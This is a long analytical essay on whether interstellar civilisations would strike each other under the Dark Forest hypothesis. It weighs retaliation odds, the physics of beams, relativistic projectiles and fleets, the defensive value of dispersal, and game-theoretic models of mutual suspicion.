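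For the lower end, 0.01, Korhonen cites a suggestion that about a million deaths and the loss of a sizeable part of a country's infrastructure would be enough to deter an attack. The figure in the source, a 2009 report by the Federation of American Scientists, is a million casualties, which includes the injured. In the report's calculation for 100-kiloton warheads on twelve Russian industrial sites, about 249,000 people die and nearly a million more are injured. Even a million deaths would be only about 0.3 per cent of the American population, or 0.003. Both corrections lower the threshold, which helps Korhonen's case.

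Estimates of how much damage a country must threaten to deter an attack range from one city to 300 urban targets, even for just the United States and Russia. None of them is a measured breaking point, and nobody has an estimate for another species. Blair and colleagues report that the planners of New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the two countries, assumed that a stable deterrent had to be able to hit 150 to 300 urban targets. Boyd thinks that a single nuclear explosion in an American city might be enough, and quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who wrote that leaders would recognise a decision that cost them even one city as "a catastrophic blunder". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which is critical of small arsenals, points out that American officials once set a damage standard mainly because it was an easy one to meet when they were asked how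 much force was enough.

The step from ten cities to a probability raises a further difficulty. Blair and colleagues had in mind a loss that was certain to follow, but Korhonen compares a certain loss of a tenth directly with a 0.185 chance of punishment. The two are comparable if punishment means losing everything and the attacker is indifferent between losing a tenth of its people for certain and running a one-in-ten risk of extinction. Most species would surely find the risk of extinction worse, which favours Korhonen. The assumption of total loss is more doubtful. If a reprisal destroys only a fraction f of what the attacker has, the expected loss is 0.185f, which exceeds 0.1 only when f is above about 0.54. For the lower threshold of 0.01, an f of just over a twentieth is enough. The threat is therefore strongest against a civilisation that lives on one planet.

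### The danger of waiting

Korhonen's formula leaves out h, the danger of waiting. In the inequality from the first section, with C equal to G, a 0.185 risk of reprisal deters only an attacker that puts h below 0.185. An attacker that puts h at 0.3 should strike if it is 95 per cent sure of each factor, but hold back if it is 90 per cent sure. We can't use the human thresholds to decide whether such an attacker would be deterred, because they describe what states would risk when they expected to survive by doing nothing. Korhonen partly acknowledges this, writing that advanced civilisations will not gamble with even small parts of their heartland unless they have "absolutely no other option". Advocates of the Dark Forest argument think the attacker has no other option.

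Boyd considers a similar objection about the United States, that its leaders might accept far more danger to defend a vital interest than they would in peacetime. He doubts that anyone could sincerely hold such different attitudes to a nuclear explosion. But the United States can usually back down, and a civilisation that believed its neighbour would probably destroy it would have better reason to accept that danger.

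Korhonen's argument does bear on h indirectly. If the prospect of retaliation would stop A from attacking B, it should also stop B from attacking A, so A has less to fear from waiting. This helps only while A can still hurt B. If B outgrew A completely, as Liu's technological explosion allows, B would have no reprisal to fear, and A would be relying on Korhonen's second assumption, that B would have no reason to attack.

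### When the target cannot hit back

Much of the result depends on the second assumption. One side may be millions of years ahead and immune to anything the other could do, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Korhonen argues that such a civilisation has no reason to attack, because it would gain no security, does not need the target's raw materials, and would lose any benefits trade might have brought. On this argument, the only civilisations with a motive to attack are those that the target could harm, and those can be deterred.

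This works if the target can never become a threat, but a young civilisation that cannot retaliate today might be dangerous in a thousand years. The attacker fears what the target may do later, while the reprisal depends on what the target can do when the weapon arrives or what survivors can rebuild afterwards. Korhonen recognises this gap and compares any paranoid aliens listening for Earth to the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet atomic bomb. The target keeps developing while the weapon travels, which helps to close the gap. Even so, the threat of punishment deters least when the target is a civilisation like the infant that Liu's hunter shoots.

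Some motives for attack have nothing to do with the target's strength. Kent's quiet species might destroy a harmless neighbour because its noise could attract predators. Korhonen allows that aliens might consider the elimination of "inferior" species a sacred duty, whatever the risk, and that very advanced civilisations may have their own reasons to attack. By the inequality, an attacker that faces no reprisal will strike whenever G exceeds C, even if h is zero. Only the attacker's lack of interest then protects the target, and a threat of punishment adds no protection.

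Korhonen also doubts that ancient, hostile civilisations are common, because they would have had time to place automated sentinels around most stars and would not have waited for their victims to develop technology. Humanity's survival is some evidence that no such sentinel is watching the solar system. It is weaker evidence against younger hostile civilisations that have only recently started to look.

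### Whether survivors would strike back

The formula also assumes that a civilisation able to retaliate will do so. By the time it has to choose, deterrence has failed, and killing the attackers will not bring anyone back. Kavka (2022), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence undermines widely accepted principles linking the morality of an action to that of the person who performs it. A people might be right to intend retaliation, because the intention keeps attackers away, but still be wrong to carry it out against billions who had no say in the attack. An attacker that expected its victims to reason this way might discount the threat.

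But survivors could have a practical reason to fire. Their enemy has tried to exterminate them and may try again, so a counterstrike that cripples it is partly self-defence. Firing would also reveal that somebody is still alive, and survivors with a good hiding place have the most to lose by giving it away. Korhonen accepts that some survivors might prefer to stay hidden for this reason.

Revenge does not require any such calculation. Boyd argues that a state that has suffered a nuclear attack may have so little left to lose that its leaders are as hard to restrain as terrorists. Korhonen thinks some of the usual reasons for holding back would disappear between stars. Retaliation can hardly be disproportionate to an attack meant to kill a whole species, and it would not poison the survivors' own biosphere. The survivors may also have few inhibitions about killing aliens, but Korhonen admits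 that the attacker may have equally few, which makes the first strike easier too.

Deterrence weakens but does not disappear when an attacker is unsure whether survivors would choose to retaliate. If survivors who could retaliate do so only half the time, the risk in Korhonen's first case falls from 0.185 to about 0.118. If they never do, the remaining risk is the 0.05 from third parties.

A defender could make retaliation automatic, so that it would not depend on a decision by survivors. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn wrote that there will be an advantage in striking first under most postures that do not involve "automatic mutual annihilation". One automatic system would be the avenging fleet that Gwern Branwen considers, which sets off when the signal from home stops. An attacker from another star cannot check whether an announced system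 exists, and a civilisation without one could make the same announcement, so the system deters mainly by making attackers wonder whether any given target has one. If the transmitter broke, the fleet might also set off to attack a neighbour that had done nothing, and neighbours who suspected this could happen would have more reason to strike first.

### Retaliation without forces on alert

To find out whether nuclear powers need missiles on alert, Blair and colleagues simulated nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia, with at least 100 runs for each set of conditions. They divided each side's forces into single-warhead missiles that crews could make ready in hours and a more varied group that needed much longer. With 1,000 warheads on each side, or even 500, an aggressor faced retaliation against more than 100 cities. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011),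 the technical account, found that enough of the single-warhead missiles survived to deter an attack, even if the attacker had limited missile defences.

Part of the reason was that the attacker used up more warheads than it destroyed. That ratio need not hold in space, but flight times of decades or centuries leave survivors years to prepare a reprisal. They might not need a finished weapon if they kept the knowledge and industry to build one. Boyd makes a similar point about nuclear states. American counterterrorism policy treats anyone with the material for a bomb as a nuclear threat, and by that standard a strike that destroyed every assembled warhead would still leave the enemy able to retaliate. An interstellar attacker would have to destroy the target's capacity to rebuild as well as its arsenal, which is a much larger task.

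Slow retaliation is a weaker deterrent, but it can still deter a preventive strike. At 200 light years, a reprisal arrives at least 400 years after the original launch. Unless the leaders who ordered the attack live far longer than humans do, they will be long dead by then and might not care. But a preventive strike is itself meant to avert a danger that may be centuries away, so leaders who ignored harm on that timescale would have little reason to launch one. An attacker could consistently disregard both the neighbour's future strength and the neighbour's revenge only if it wanted something other than safety.

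## The case that dispersal makes attack cost more than it gains

Deterrence by denial can work even on an attacker that does not fear punishment, as long as it weighs what an attack would use up against what it would gain. The most detailed case for denial in space is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay that the AI researcher Beren Millidge published in November 2025. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video. Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, had reached a similar view by 2023, when he told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that distance makes the universe much safer for those who keep moving.

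Millidge imagines a war between two galaxy-spanning civilisations, each with the energy of a whole galaxy and nothing useful left to invent. They are 2.5 million light years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is close for galaxies. The attacker can use beams of light, relativistic projectiles or an invasion fleet. Wiblin concludes that a defender who has prepared for all three would survive, and that the attacker would almost certainly use up more than it could win. In the inequality from the first section, p is then small and C exceeds G. Several of the physical figures behind this conclusion are wrong or missing, and correcting them sometimes helps the attacker.

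### Beams

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around a star. If the collectors turn sunlight into laser light and keep their waves in step, they can focus it like a single lens as wide as the whole array. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to an educational video on interstellar war, describes such an attack on Earth from 42 light years away. The attackers use about 1 per cent of their star's output. The beam strikes the exposed half of the planet with the intensity of about three million Suns, boils the seas and melts the crust. Nobody on Earth has any warning, because no light from the weapon arrives before the beam does.

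Wiblin imagines an attack between galaxies in which many swarms fire at one point and deliver 10^35 watts, about the output of 260 million Suns. He says that this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds, but pulling the planet apart against its own gravity requires about 2 × 10^32 joules, so it would take about two milliseconds. At that rate, the attacker could break up only about 450 such planets a second instead of hundreds of thousands.

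Diffraction, the spreading of any beam as it travels, is a more serious constraint. Kulkarni, Lubin and Zhang (2016), in *Relativistic Solutions to Directed Energy*, call it a major drawback even for pushing gram-sized probes towards the nearest stars, because less and less of the light reaches the sail. The radius of the spot at the far end is about

r = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the lens.

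For infrared light with a wavelength of one micron, a lens 5,000 km wide produces a spot at 2.5 million light years with a radius of nearly 6 million km, about 900 times Earth's. Shrinking the spot to the size of Earth takes a lens 4.5 million km wide. Shrinking it to a radius of 300 km takes a lens about 0.6 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique of Millidge, rightly objects that lenses thousands of kilometres wide are far too small, but the width it gives instead is at least a thousand times what the formula requires. A lens of 0.6 AU would fit inside a Dyson swarm with a radius of 1 AU. The swarm would have to keep its collectors in step to within a fraction of a micron, which is extremely hard but breaks no known law of physics.

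The critique also argues that emitters spread across a galaxy cannot act as one lens, since a coordinating signal takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. This delay prevents the whole galaxy from changing targets quickly, but it does not rule out an attack planned far ahead. Each star's array can focus its own beam, and the beams only need to arrive at the same place at the same time.

Beams are therefore as dangerous as Millidge says to anything whose position the attacker can predict, including stars, the swarms around them, planets, and any industry near the black hole at a galaxy's centre. Millidge suggests that a defender might shelter behind a large black hole, which would absorb a beam aimed straight at it. The critique points out that the black hole's gravity also bends passing light inwards, so an attacker could aim slightly to one side and the beam would be focused on the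 defender.

### How far a target can move

A target's best protection against a beam is to move out of its path before it arrives. The attacker aims using light that left the target 2d/c before the beam arrives, where d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If the target changes its velocity by v just after that light leaves, it can be anywhere within about 2dv/c of where the attacker expects it.

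The table shows what a change of 1 km/s achieves, ignoring gravity. The beam passes through everything along its line of sight, so the attacker has to search a disc rather than a sphere. The last column assumes that a pulse of a billion joules per square metre, enough to vaporise about 1.5 centimetres of steel, is lethal. The attacker has the power output of one Sun in the first two rows and 10^35 watts in the third.

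| Distance | Targeting lag | Radius of the disc | Spots of 300 km radius needed to cover it | Time to hit every part of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 4 AU | 4 × 10^12 | 38 days |
| 200 light years | 400 years | 84 AU | 2 × 10^15 | 42 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | 3 × 10^23 | 25 years |

The attacker could instead spread its beam over the whole disc, but at 200 light years the entire output of a star like the Sun would then come to less than one watt per square metre, compared with about 1,361 for sunlight at Earth. Across the 17-light-year disc, 10^35 watts would come to about 1.3 watts per square metre. Sandberg makes the same point about starlight aimed loosely at a whole planetary system, whose inhabitants would only see a bright star.

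He sees a general trade-off between information and energy. Someone who knows exactly where you are can aim a laser at your heart. With less information they need a machine gun, and with less still they have to blow up the neighbourhood. The targeting lag leaves the attacker with less information, so the attack needs more energy.

The attack is less hopeless than the number of shots makes it look, because the attacker is limited by the energy needed per square metre. Firing for 25 years per habitat would take a great deal of energy but is possible. A civilisation spread over a whole galaxy has many habitats, but their discs overlap. To strike every part of a galaxy 100,000 light years across once, seen face-on, an attacker with 10^35 watts would have to fire for about 220 million years. If the habitats had ten metres of rock around them, this would take some 300 times as long, or more than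 60 billion years. The stars of a large galaxy together emit nearer 10^37 watts, and using all of it would make both times a hundred times shorter. The attacker would also have to sweep the galaxy more than once, because some habitats would drift into areas already covered.

Neither Millidge nor Wiblin compares the energy an attack would use with the energy it would gain, though the claim that attack is a net loss depends on that comparison. A captured galaxy could supply energy for many billions of years, so a war that consumed the attacker's output for 2 million years, or even 220 million, might still yield more than it used. The defender's movement alone therefore doesn't make attack a net loss, but movement combined with thick shielding probably does, especially since the attacker would still have to send somebody to take possession after a beam attack.

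Gravity weakens the protection for anyone who stays near a star. Suppose a habitat orbits a Sun-like star at Earth's distance, travelling at about 30 km/s. A single velocity change of 1 km/s leaves it in orbit, between about 0.88 and 1.15 AU from the star. Within about five years it could be anywhere in that ring, but longer lags don't enlarge the area an attacker must cover. Seen face-on, the ring holds about 1.4 × 10^11 spots, and an attacker with the Sun's full output could light all of it at seven times the strength of sunlight on Earth. Mirrors might keep the inhabitants alive, but they would still be in danger.

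This is a good reason for the most drastic part of the proposed defence. Wiblin recommends that a civilisation extract the hydrogen from its stars and share it among billions of mobile habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors while following random courses through the galaxy. Away from a star, the displacement caused by a small change of velocity keeps growing for as long as the lag lasts. A habitat completes only about a fiftieth of an orbit around the galaxy in 5 million years, so ignoring gravity in the table's last row introduces little error.

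### Relativistic projectiles

A projectile can change course after launch, which a beam can't. It can also do enormous damage without a warhead. Korhonen calculates the energy of a 1,000 kg spacecraft at various speeds, shown below in gigatons of TNT. The largest nuclear test released 0.05 to 0.06 gigatons, about half the energy of this spacecraft at a tenth of light speed. The last column shows how long after the light from the launch the projectile would arrive, for an attacker 200 light years away and ignoring the time spent accelerating.

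| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Impact energy (gigatons) | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 1,800 years |
| 0.25 | 0.709 | 600 years |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 200 years |
| 0.75 | 11 | 67 years |
| 0.99 | 130.8 | 2 years |

In the 2023 interview, Wiblin asked Sandberg about Gwern Branwen's worry in *Colder Wars* that a fast enough object would give its victims no time to react. Sandberg agreed that it would be devastating and very hard to see coming. But the attacker has to aim it, and a planet is the easiest target because its position is predictable. A habitat orbiting the planet sometimes adjusts its course, and the projectile may miss if the habitat is 100 metres from where the attacker expected. A spacecraft that can manoeuvre freely is even harder to hit. Branwen's four conditions describe the danger to people on planets fairly well, but people who have left planets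 face much less of it.

Sandberg's answer works against a projectile that cannot observe its target in flight. One with sensors and thrusters can track the target and correct its course as it approaches. In Wiblin's account, it surveys the defender's galaxy during its last tens of thousands of years of flight, selects a habitat and steers towards it until impact. The targeting lag that defeats a beam becomes very small. At one light-second from its target, a projectile travelling at 0.9 of light speed detects where the habitat was one second earlier and hits it 1.1 seconds later. Sandberg admits that a missile with inside information could still be a problem, and that he has not worked out what the ultimate missile would be.

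The defender therefore only has to push the projectile off course, not destroy it, because space is so empty that a projectile that misses will probably never hit anything. If the projectile has 4,000 seconds left to fly, the defender must give it a sideways velocity of 25 metres per second to make it miss by 100 km. If the projectile carries thrusters that can cancel that push, the defender must keep pushing until the thrusters run out of fuel.

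Deflecting a projectile takes the defender far less energy than launching it takes the attacker. Each tonne of projectile at 0.9 of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10^20 joules. Light pressure alone can give that tonne a sideways velocity of 25 metres per second for about 1.7 × 10^13 joules, nearly seven million times less. A laser that boils material off the surface needs even less, because the escaping vapour pushes harder than the light does. Suppose the attacker fits thrusters good for 10 km/s of sideways velocity. The defender then needs 400 times as much energy, but the attacker has still used about 17,000 times as much as the defender. The anonymous critique's objection to low-energy deflection is that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside takes about 10^20 joules. That figure is several times too high even for light pressure, and it is still only about a millionth of the energy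 the attacker put into the projectile.

Seeing the projectile in time is harder. At 0.9 of light speed it crosses the last light-hour in 4,000 seconds, but light that leaves it at the start of that stretch takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target, so an observer there has only 400 seconds' warning. A laser fired at once meets the projectile about 210 seconds before impact, and the push then has to change its velocity by about 475 metres per second. For the laser light to reach the projectile 4,000 seconds before impact, defenders at the target must spot it when it is 19 light-hours away, or about 137 AU. The push must also come from the side, so some of the lasers have to be well away from whatever they protect.

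Present technology would give little warning of an attack. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble could in theory detect the heat of an incoming Daedalus probe, a 1970s design for a fusion-powered starship, at 10 to 20 AU. Even at only 0.12 of light speed, the probe would arrive 12 to 24 hours later. A deliberate weapon would be harder to see. Wiblin proposes sentinel probes far outside the defender's galaxy, telescope arrays light years across, and clouds of dust on the likely approaches that would slow incoming projectiles and make them glow. The whole defence depends on how well an attacker could hide the heat of its projectiles.

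Attackers can also shorten the warning by using faster projectiles, so great distance alone doesn't guarantee a long one. From 2.5 million light years away, a projectile at 0.9 of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light of its launch, which is the kind of warning Wiblin has in mind. Kurzgesagt describes a missile that travels at 0.999999996 of light speed. Over the same distance, it would arrive less than four days after the light of its launch, plus whatever time it spent accelerating. Close to the speed of light, ten times the energy per kilogram cuts the warning to about a hundredth.

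A rocket needs an enormous amount of energy to reach such speeds. Kurzgesagt's missile has a 300 kg warhead that hits as hard as the asteroid associated with the end of the dinosaurs. It burns about 590,000 tonnes of matter and antimatter to reach its final speed, and only about half a per cent of the fuel's energy ends up in the warhead. Making the antimatter wastes far more energy. According to the notes, a civilisation using 1 per cent of its star's output could make enough for a thousand missiles in 102.5 days, but this figure covers only one kilogram of warhead per missile, and at 300 kg each it would take about 84 years. In total, the attackers use roughly nine million times the energy they deliver. They might reduce the waste by pushing the missile with lasers from home, though diffraction limits how long the push can last.

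Dust may also limit how fast a probe can travel. Sandberg explains that a grain of dust hitting a probe near light speed explodes like a small nuclear weapon, and that the thin gas between stars acts like a particle beam. Above a certain speed, no shield made of ordinary atoms can hold, because the impact energy exceeds the strength of chemical bonds. Astronomers can observe fine dust but know little about how much gravel there is. An attacker can still send many small projectiles and accept that some will not arrive.

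Sending many small projectiles is also the obvious way to overwhelm the defence. At 0.9 of light speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries the energy of a 28-megaton bomb, enough to destroy a habitat. The defender must find and deflect every fragment separately, so it may run short of sensors or time long before it runs short of energy. Wiblin accepts that the network would have to work almost perfectly under heavy attack, with a lot of spare capacity. Dispersal makes failures tolerable because a fragment that gets through destroys one habitat among billions. On Earth, the same fragment would destroy a city, and a large projectile could destroy everything.

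These defensive lasers also look threatening to a civilisation's neighbours. An array wide enough to deflect projectiles far from home may also be wide enough to burn planets around other stars, and Wiblin notes that any responsible owner of a Dyson swarm would build such lasers anyway. A neighbour cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or attack. Jervis's security dilemma therefore remains even if defence has the advantage, and its effect depends on how much the neighbour has within a beam's reach.

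### Invasion fleets

A fleet is the only one of the three weapons that can take over what the defender has, but it is also the weakest. Beams and projectiles arrive at full speed, while ships full of settlers or machines have to stop. In Wiblin's scenario, the ships spend thousands of years slowing down with their exhaust pointed at the defenders, which reveals their position. The ships are also more complicated than a projectile and easier to break. The survivors then face an enemy with all its industry close by, while their own supplies are millions of light years behind them.

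A rocket that has to stop at its destination needs a much larger starting mass than one that doesn't, because it must also accelerate its braking fuel. With the best antimatter engine Kurzgesagt considers, a ship needs a starting mass of about 8.4 tonnes for every tonne it brings to 0.9 of light speed. If it must also stop, it needs 8.4 × 8.4, or about 71 tonnes. Wiblin says slowing down takes basically the same amount of equipment again as speeding up, which is a large underestimate for a rocket.

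The anonymous critique points out that a ship could get round this by braking with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space and needs no fuel. If lasers at home also launch the ship, the fuel problem disappears. But the sail gives off radiation as it slows the ship, so the defenders still see it coming and have a long time to prepare.

Even over short interstellar distances, an invasion fleet would arrive with outdated information about its target. Kurzgesagt imagines invaders who travel 42 light years at a quarter of light speed and reach Earth in 2023. The journey takes 168 years, so they would have left in 1855, when the latest light reaching them from Earth dated from 1813. They would have equipped themselves to fight Napoleon's armies but would face nuclear weapons. A mature civilisation with nothing left to invent would not surprise its invaders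 with new weapons, though it could still have moved or rebuilt everything on their maps.

The attacker's best hope may be to send a single self-replicating machine instead of a fleet. If the machine got past the defences, it could settle in an unwatched part of the defender's galaxy, copy itself and build weapons there. It would then attack from light years away instead of millions of light years, so the targeting lag would be correspondingly short. Wiblin calls this the attacker's ideal, but thinks a defender could prevent it by watching its whole galaxy for unexplained activity.

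### The price of living dispersed

A habitat needs little propellant to make its position hard to predict. If the enemy is 200 light years away, light from the habitat takes 200 years to reach it and a beam takes another 200 years to come back. In those 400 years, a velocity change of 100 metres per second would carry the habitat about 8 AU from its expected position. A beam with the Sun's whole output, spread over the area where the habitat might be, would be about a twentieth as strong as sunlight on Earth, although an attacker could still sweep that area with killing pulses in about five months. A habitat that made one such change every century for a million years would need a total velocity change of 1,000 km/s. With an engine whose exhaust leaves at 10,000 km/s, which fusion might achieve, that would use up about a tenth of the habitat's mass.

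Giving up the stars is a greater sacrifice. A star is a fusion reactor that nobody has to build, and a swarm of collectors is a simple way to use it. Wiblin accepts that extracting the hydrogen and fusing it in billions of separate reactors is less efficient, but doesn't say by how much. The defender also has to build the sensors, the lasers and enough spare copies of both. Sunlit settlements may remain useful, but Millidge would treat them as expendable, so anything the civilisation can't do without must be somewhere else.

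Slow communication may be the biggest drawback of dispersal. If a billion habitats were spread evenly through a disc-shaped galaxy 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, neighbours would be about 20 light years apart. A question and its answer would take 40 years, compared with minutes or hours around a single star. Millidge expects this delay to hurt most if the inhabitants are very large artificial minds, since the parts of such a mind must be close together to think quickly. Being compact makes a mind more capable, but also a better target.

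A civilisation cannot wait until it sees an enemy to decide whether to disperse. If it lives in a few dense centres and plans to scatter when threatened, a beam may destroy those centres without warning. It has to bear the burden of dispersal all the time, against an attack that may never come. Many civilisations might reasonably decline, particularly if they think h is small, and some of those would be wrong.

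Dispersal also has a political drawback. Korhonen expects colonies separated by interstellar distances to be very independent and to decide for themselves whether to go to war with their neighbours. A civilisation that scatters to avoid destruction may therefore stop being one civilisation. Striking a capital would not destroy it, but it also could not promise that none of its habitats would attack anyone.

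### Who would attack anyway

If a civilisation does disperse, this changes its own incentives as well as the odds of a successful strike against it. For a people who live in a billion moving habitats, L is a small part of what they have, so they have much less reason to strike first out of fear. They also fear retaliation less for the same reason, so whether they attack depends on how C compares with G. In the Dark Forest argument, a frightened civilisation can only stay silent or attack. Dispersal is a third option that does not require it to trust anyone.

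With fear mostly gone, an attacker would need another motive. Wiblin argues that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading the one next door. An attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake is an exception, as Millidge also grants. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cared only about reducing suffering, which might want to take resources away from a neighbour it believed was causing pain, however happy the neighbour was on average. For such an attacker, G is very large, and no finite cost is certain to deter it. Wiblin replies that if it wants to stop its neighbour from doing some particular thing, it could probably achieve this with fewer resources by negotiating than by fighting. Negotiation would work only if both sides could make a bargain and keep it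 across the distance between them.

The other exception is an unprepared target. A young galaxy-spanning civilisation may have nearly everything in Dyson swarms around bright, predictable stars, and a surprise attack with beams could cripple it using modest resources. Humanity is far more exposed, because almost everyone lives on one planet whose orbit any astronomer could predict. Wiblin thinks people could place backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. That would be much better than having none, though the calculation for the ring shows that orbits close to a star do not hide a settlement very well.

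*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies but raises the broader objection that Millidge makes this result circular by assuming two equal sides, when inequality is the normal case. This is only partly fair. Offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs, and comparing equal opponents is a sensible way to measure it. Assuming equality also doesn't guarantee that the defender wins, since two equal civilisations that each lived on one planet would both be easy to destroy.

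The objection is right that if launching a projectile takes a million times the resources needed to deflect it, an attacker with ten million times the defender's resources can still overwhelm the defence. Gaps of that size are plausible. Wiblin's 10^35 watts is 260 million times the output of the Sun, so a civilisation with a galaxy's energy could more than offset the advantage that deflection gives a defender with a single star. At an earlier stage, an economy that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a million times larger in about 1,400 years, which is a very small head start on galactic timescales.

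Sandberg is more cautious than Wiblin about how far the defender's advantage extends. He thinks war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Settlers become hard to reach when they first spread out. Better engines then bring their neighbours back within range, but a conflict across a galaxy may again take too long to organise. He finds the universe clearly favourable to defence only at the largest scale, because its expansion is carrying distant galaxies apart so fast that light will eventually be unable to cross between them.

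## Does mutual suspicion alone lead to a strike?

The inequality in the first section assumes that the attacker can estimate h, the chance that the other civilisation will attack if left alone. Some of h comes from civilisations that would attack anyone. According to the Dark Forest argument, much of the rest comes from fear, because even a peaceful neighbour may attack if it expects an attack. This is the Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace fight because each fears that the other will attack. It is named after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a ruler would attack one another for safety. If fear is enough to raise h above the threshold, two civilisations could destroy each other even if neither wants anything the other has.

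### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose civilisations A and B know each other's positions, and each chooses either to wait or to strike. Peace is worth 100 to each, and losing everything is worth 0. A strike always destroys its target and reduces the attacker's payoff by 10, which accounts for the weapon and the lost chance to learn from the victim. In each cell of this illustrative matrix, A's payoff comes first.

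| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 100, 100 | 0, 90 |
| **A strikes** | 90, 0 | 45, 45 |

If both civilisations intend to strike, one will probably hit the other before the other has launched, because the gap between the dates when they become able to strike is likely to be much longer than a weapon's flight time. Each has an even chance of being first, so the expected value for each is 45, the average of 90 for striking first and 0 for being hit.

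An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Peace is an equilibrium here, since a civilisation that strikes a peaceful neighbour gets 90 instead of 100. War is also an equilibrium, since a civilisation that waits for a hostile neighbour gets 0 instead of 45. A's best choice depends on r, the probability it assigns to the possibility that B will strike. Waiting is worth 100(1 − r) and striking is worth 90(1 − r) + 45r, so striking is better once r is above 10/55, or about 0.18.

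In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to wait or strike. At r = 0.5, waiting is worth 50 and striking is worth 67.5. War is therefore risk-dominant, although both sides would be better off at peace.

Suppose that the victim of a strike still loses everything, but that survivors with a second-strike capability destroy the attacker with some probability. This lowers the payoff for striking first and raises the level of belief needed to justify a strike. The middle two rows use the chances of punishment that Korhonen obtains for attackers who are 95 and 90 per cent sure of each step.

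| Chance that retaliation destroys the attacker | Payoff for striking a peaceful neighbour | Value of r above which striking is better | Better choice at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.18 | Strike |
| 0.185 | 73 | 0.42 | Strike |
| 0.34 | 59 | 0.58 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.71 | Wait |

At even odds, waiting becomes the better choice once retaliation succeeds about 26 per cent of the time. War is still an equilibrium in every row, because a civilisation that waits while its neighbour strikes loses everything. Dispersal can remove that equilibrium. If a strike destroys only 5 of the 100, a victim that waited keeps 95, while an attacker gets at most 90. A then does better by waiting, whatever it believes about B, provided that B can't keep striking until nothing is left.

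Distance also weakens the trap because a strike between stars arrives too late to preempt an imminent attack. The r that matters to A is therefore only the chance that B would attack after A's weapon arrives. Fear that B is about to attack gives A no reason to strike, although fear of what B will do in 500 years still might.

### The trap at first contact

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that the two sides could not escape the trap by reassuring each other. Their argument rests on the view that words get their meaning from their use in a context. On this view, somebody can learn a completely unknown language, which philosophers call radical translation, only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do as they talk. An exchange of signals between stars provides no such context. Liu's civilisations can't believe a friendly message because an enemy might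 send the same one, but if this argument is right, they might not even know that the message was friendly.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that fear may drive both sides to the risk-dominant choice and possibly to mutual destruction. Dam describes the underlying game as a model of the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, with war as the risk-dominant equilibrium. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis use an informal argument to extend the game to first contact, and add that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first. They are more confident that knowing another civilisation's location would be dangerous and that people should not spread it.

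The difficulty of translation might prevent two civilisations from negotiating peace, but whether war is risk-dominant depends on the payoffs. A game written as a table has no later moves, so a failed strike, a reprisal or a dispersed target can matter only by changing those payoffs. The Cold War is also an awkward precedent for a strike, since neither side attacked the other and both built forces that could survive a first strike. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) later argued that a nearby civilisation would suggest the existence of many unobserved ones, which could help both sides avoid striking out of mutual suspicion.

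### Does fear feed on itself?

Liu's chain of suspicion seems to make fear grow without limit. Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* turns this into a calculation. It begins with π, the chance that the other civilisation will strike whatever anyone else does. At each further step, some peaceful civilisations become frightened enough to strike as well. If F(r) is the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike when they put the chance of attack at r, the next estimate is

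r(next) = π + (1 − π)F(r).

If F(r) = r, so that a 30 per cent chance of attack makes 30 per cent of peaceful civilisations strike, the chance of attack, r, rises towards certainty from any starting point above zero. Starting at π = 0.05, r reaches 0.43 after ten steps and 0.93 after fifty. An earlier version of Ou's essay drew this conclusion, but a revision in September 2026 withdrew it because the formula assumes that some peaceful civilisations will attack with almost no provocation. If they all have the same threshold of 0.3, r stays at 0.05 if it starts there, but jumps to certainty in a single step if it starts at 0.35. The outcome then depends on whether the initial danger is above the threshold, rather than on the infinite regress of suspicion. This is similar to Schelling's model, where small suspicions mostly failed to build on each other.

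In Ou's model, each strike destroys its target with probability q. If the strike fails, the target learns who launched it and strikes back with the same chance of success. A civilisation that suspects, with probability r, that the other will attack faces a risk of destruction of rq if it waits and (1 − q)q if it strikes. If the cost of the weapon is negligible, striking is better when r is greater than 1 − q. Suspicion therefore has to exceed 10 per cent when q = 0.9, and 70 per cent when q = 0.3. Assigning an enormous loss to extinction does not lower these thresholds, because a civilisation that strikes also risks extinction.

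Peace is an equilibrium as long as π is no higher than about 1 − q, while striking is risk-dominant when q is above (1 − π)/2. At π = 0.1, peace and striking are both possible outcomes for any q between 0.45 and 0.9, but striking is the safer choice. Ou uses a result by the economists Carlsson and van Damme to explain why civilisations would choose the safer option over the better outcome. Suppose each civilisation has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of q and strikes if the estimate is high enough. A civilisation whose estimate is at the switching point thinks a peaceful neighbour's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. It therefore expects such a neighbour to strike with a probability of one half, which puts the switching point at the boundary of risk dominance.

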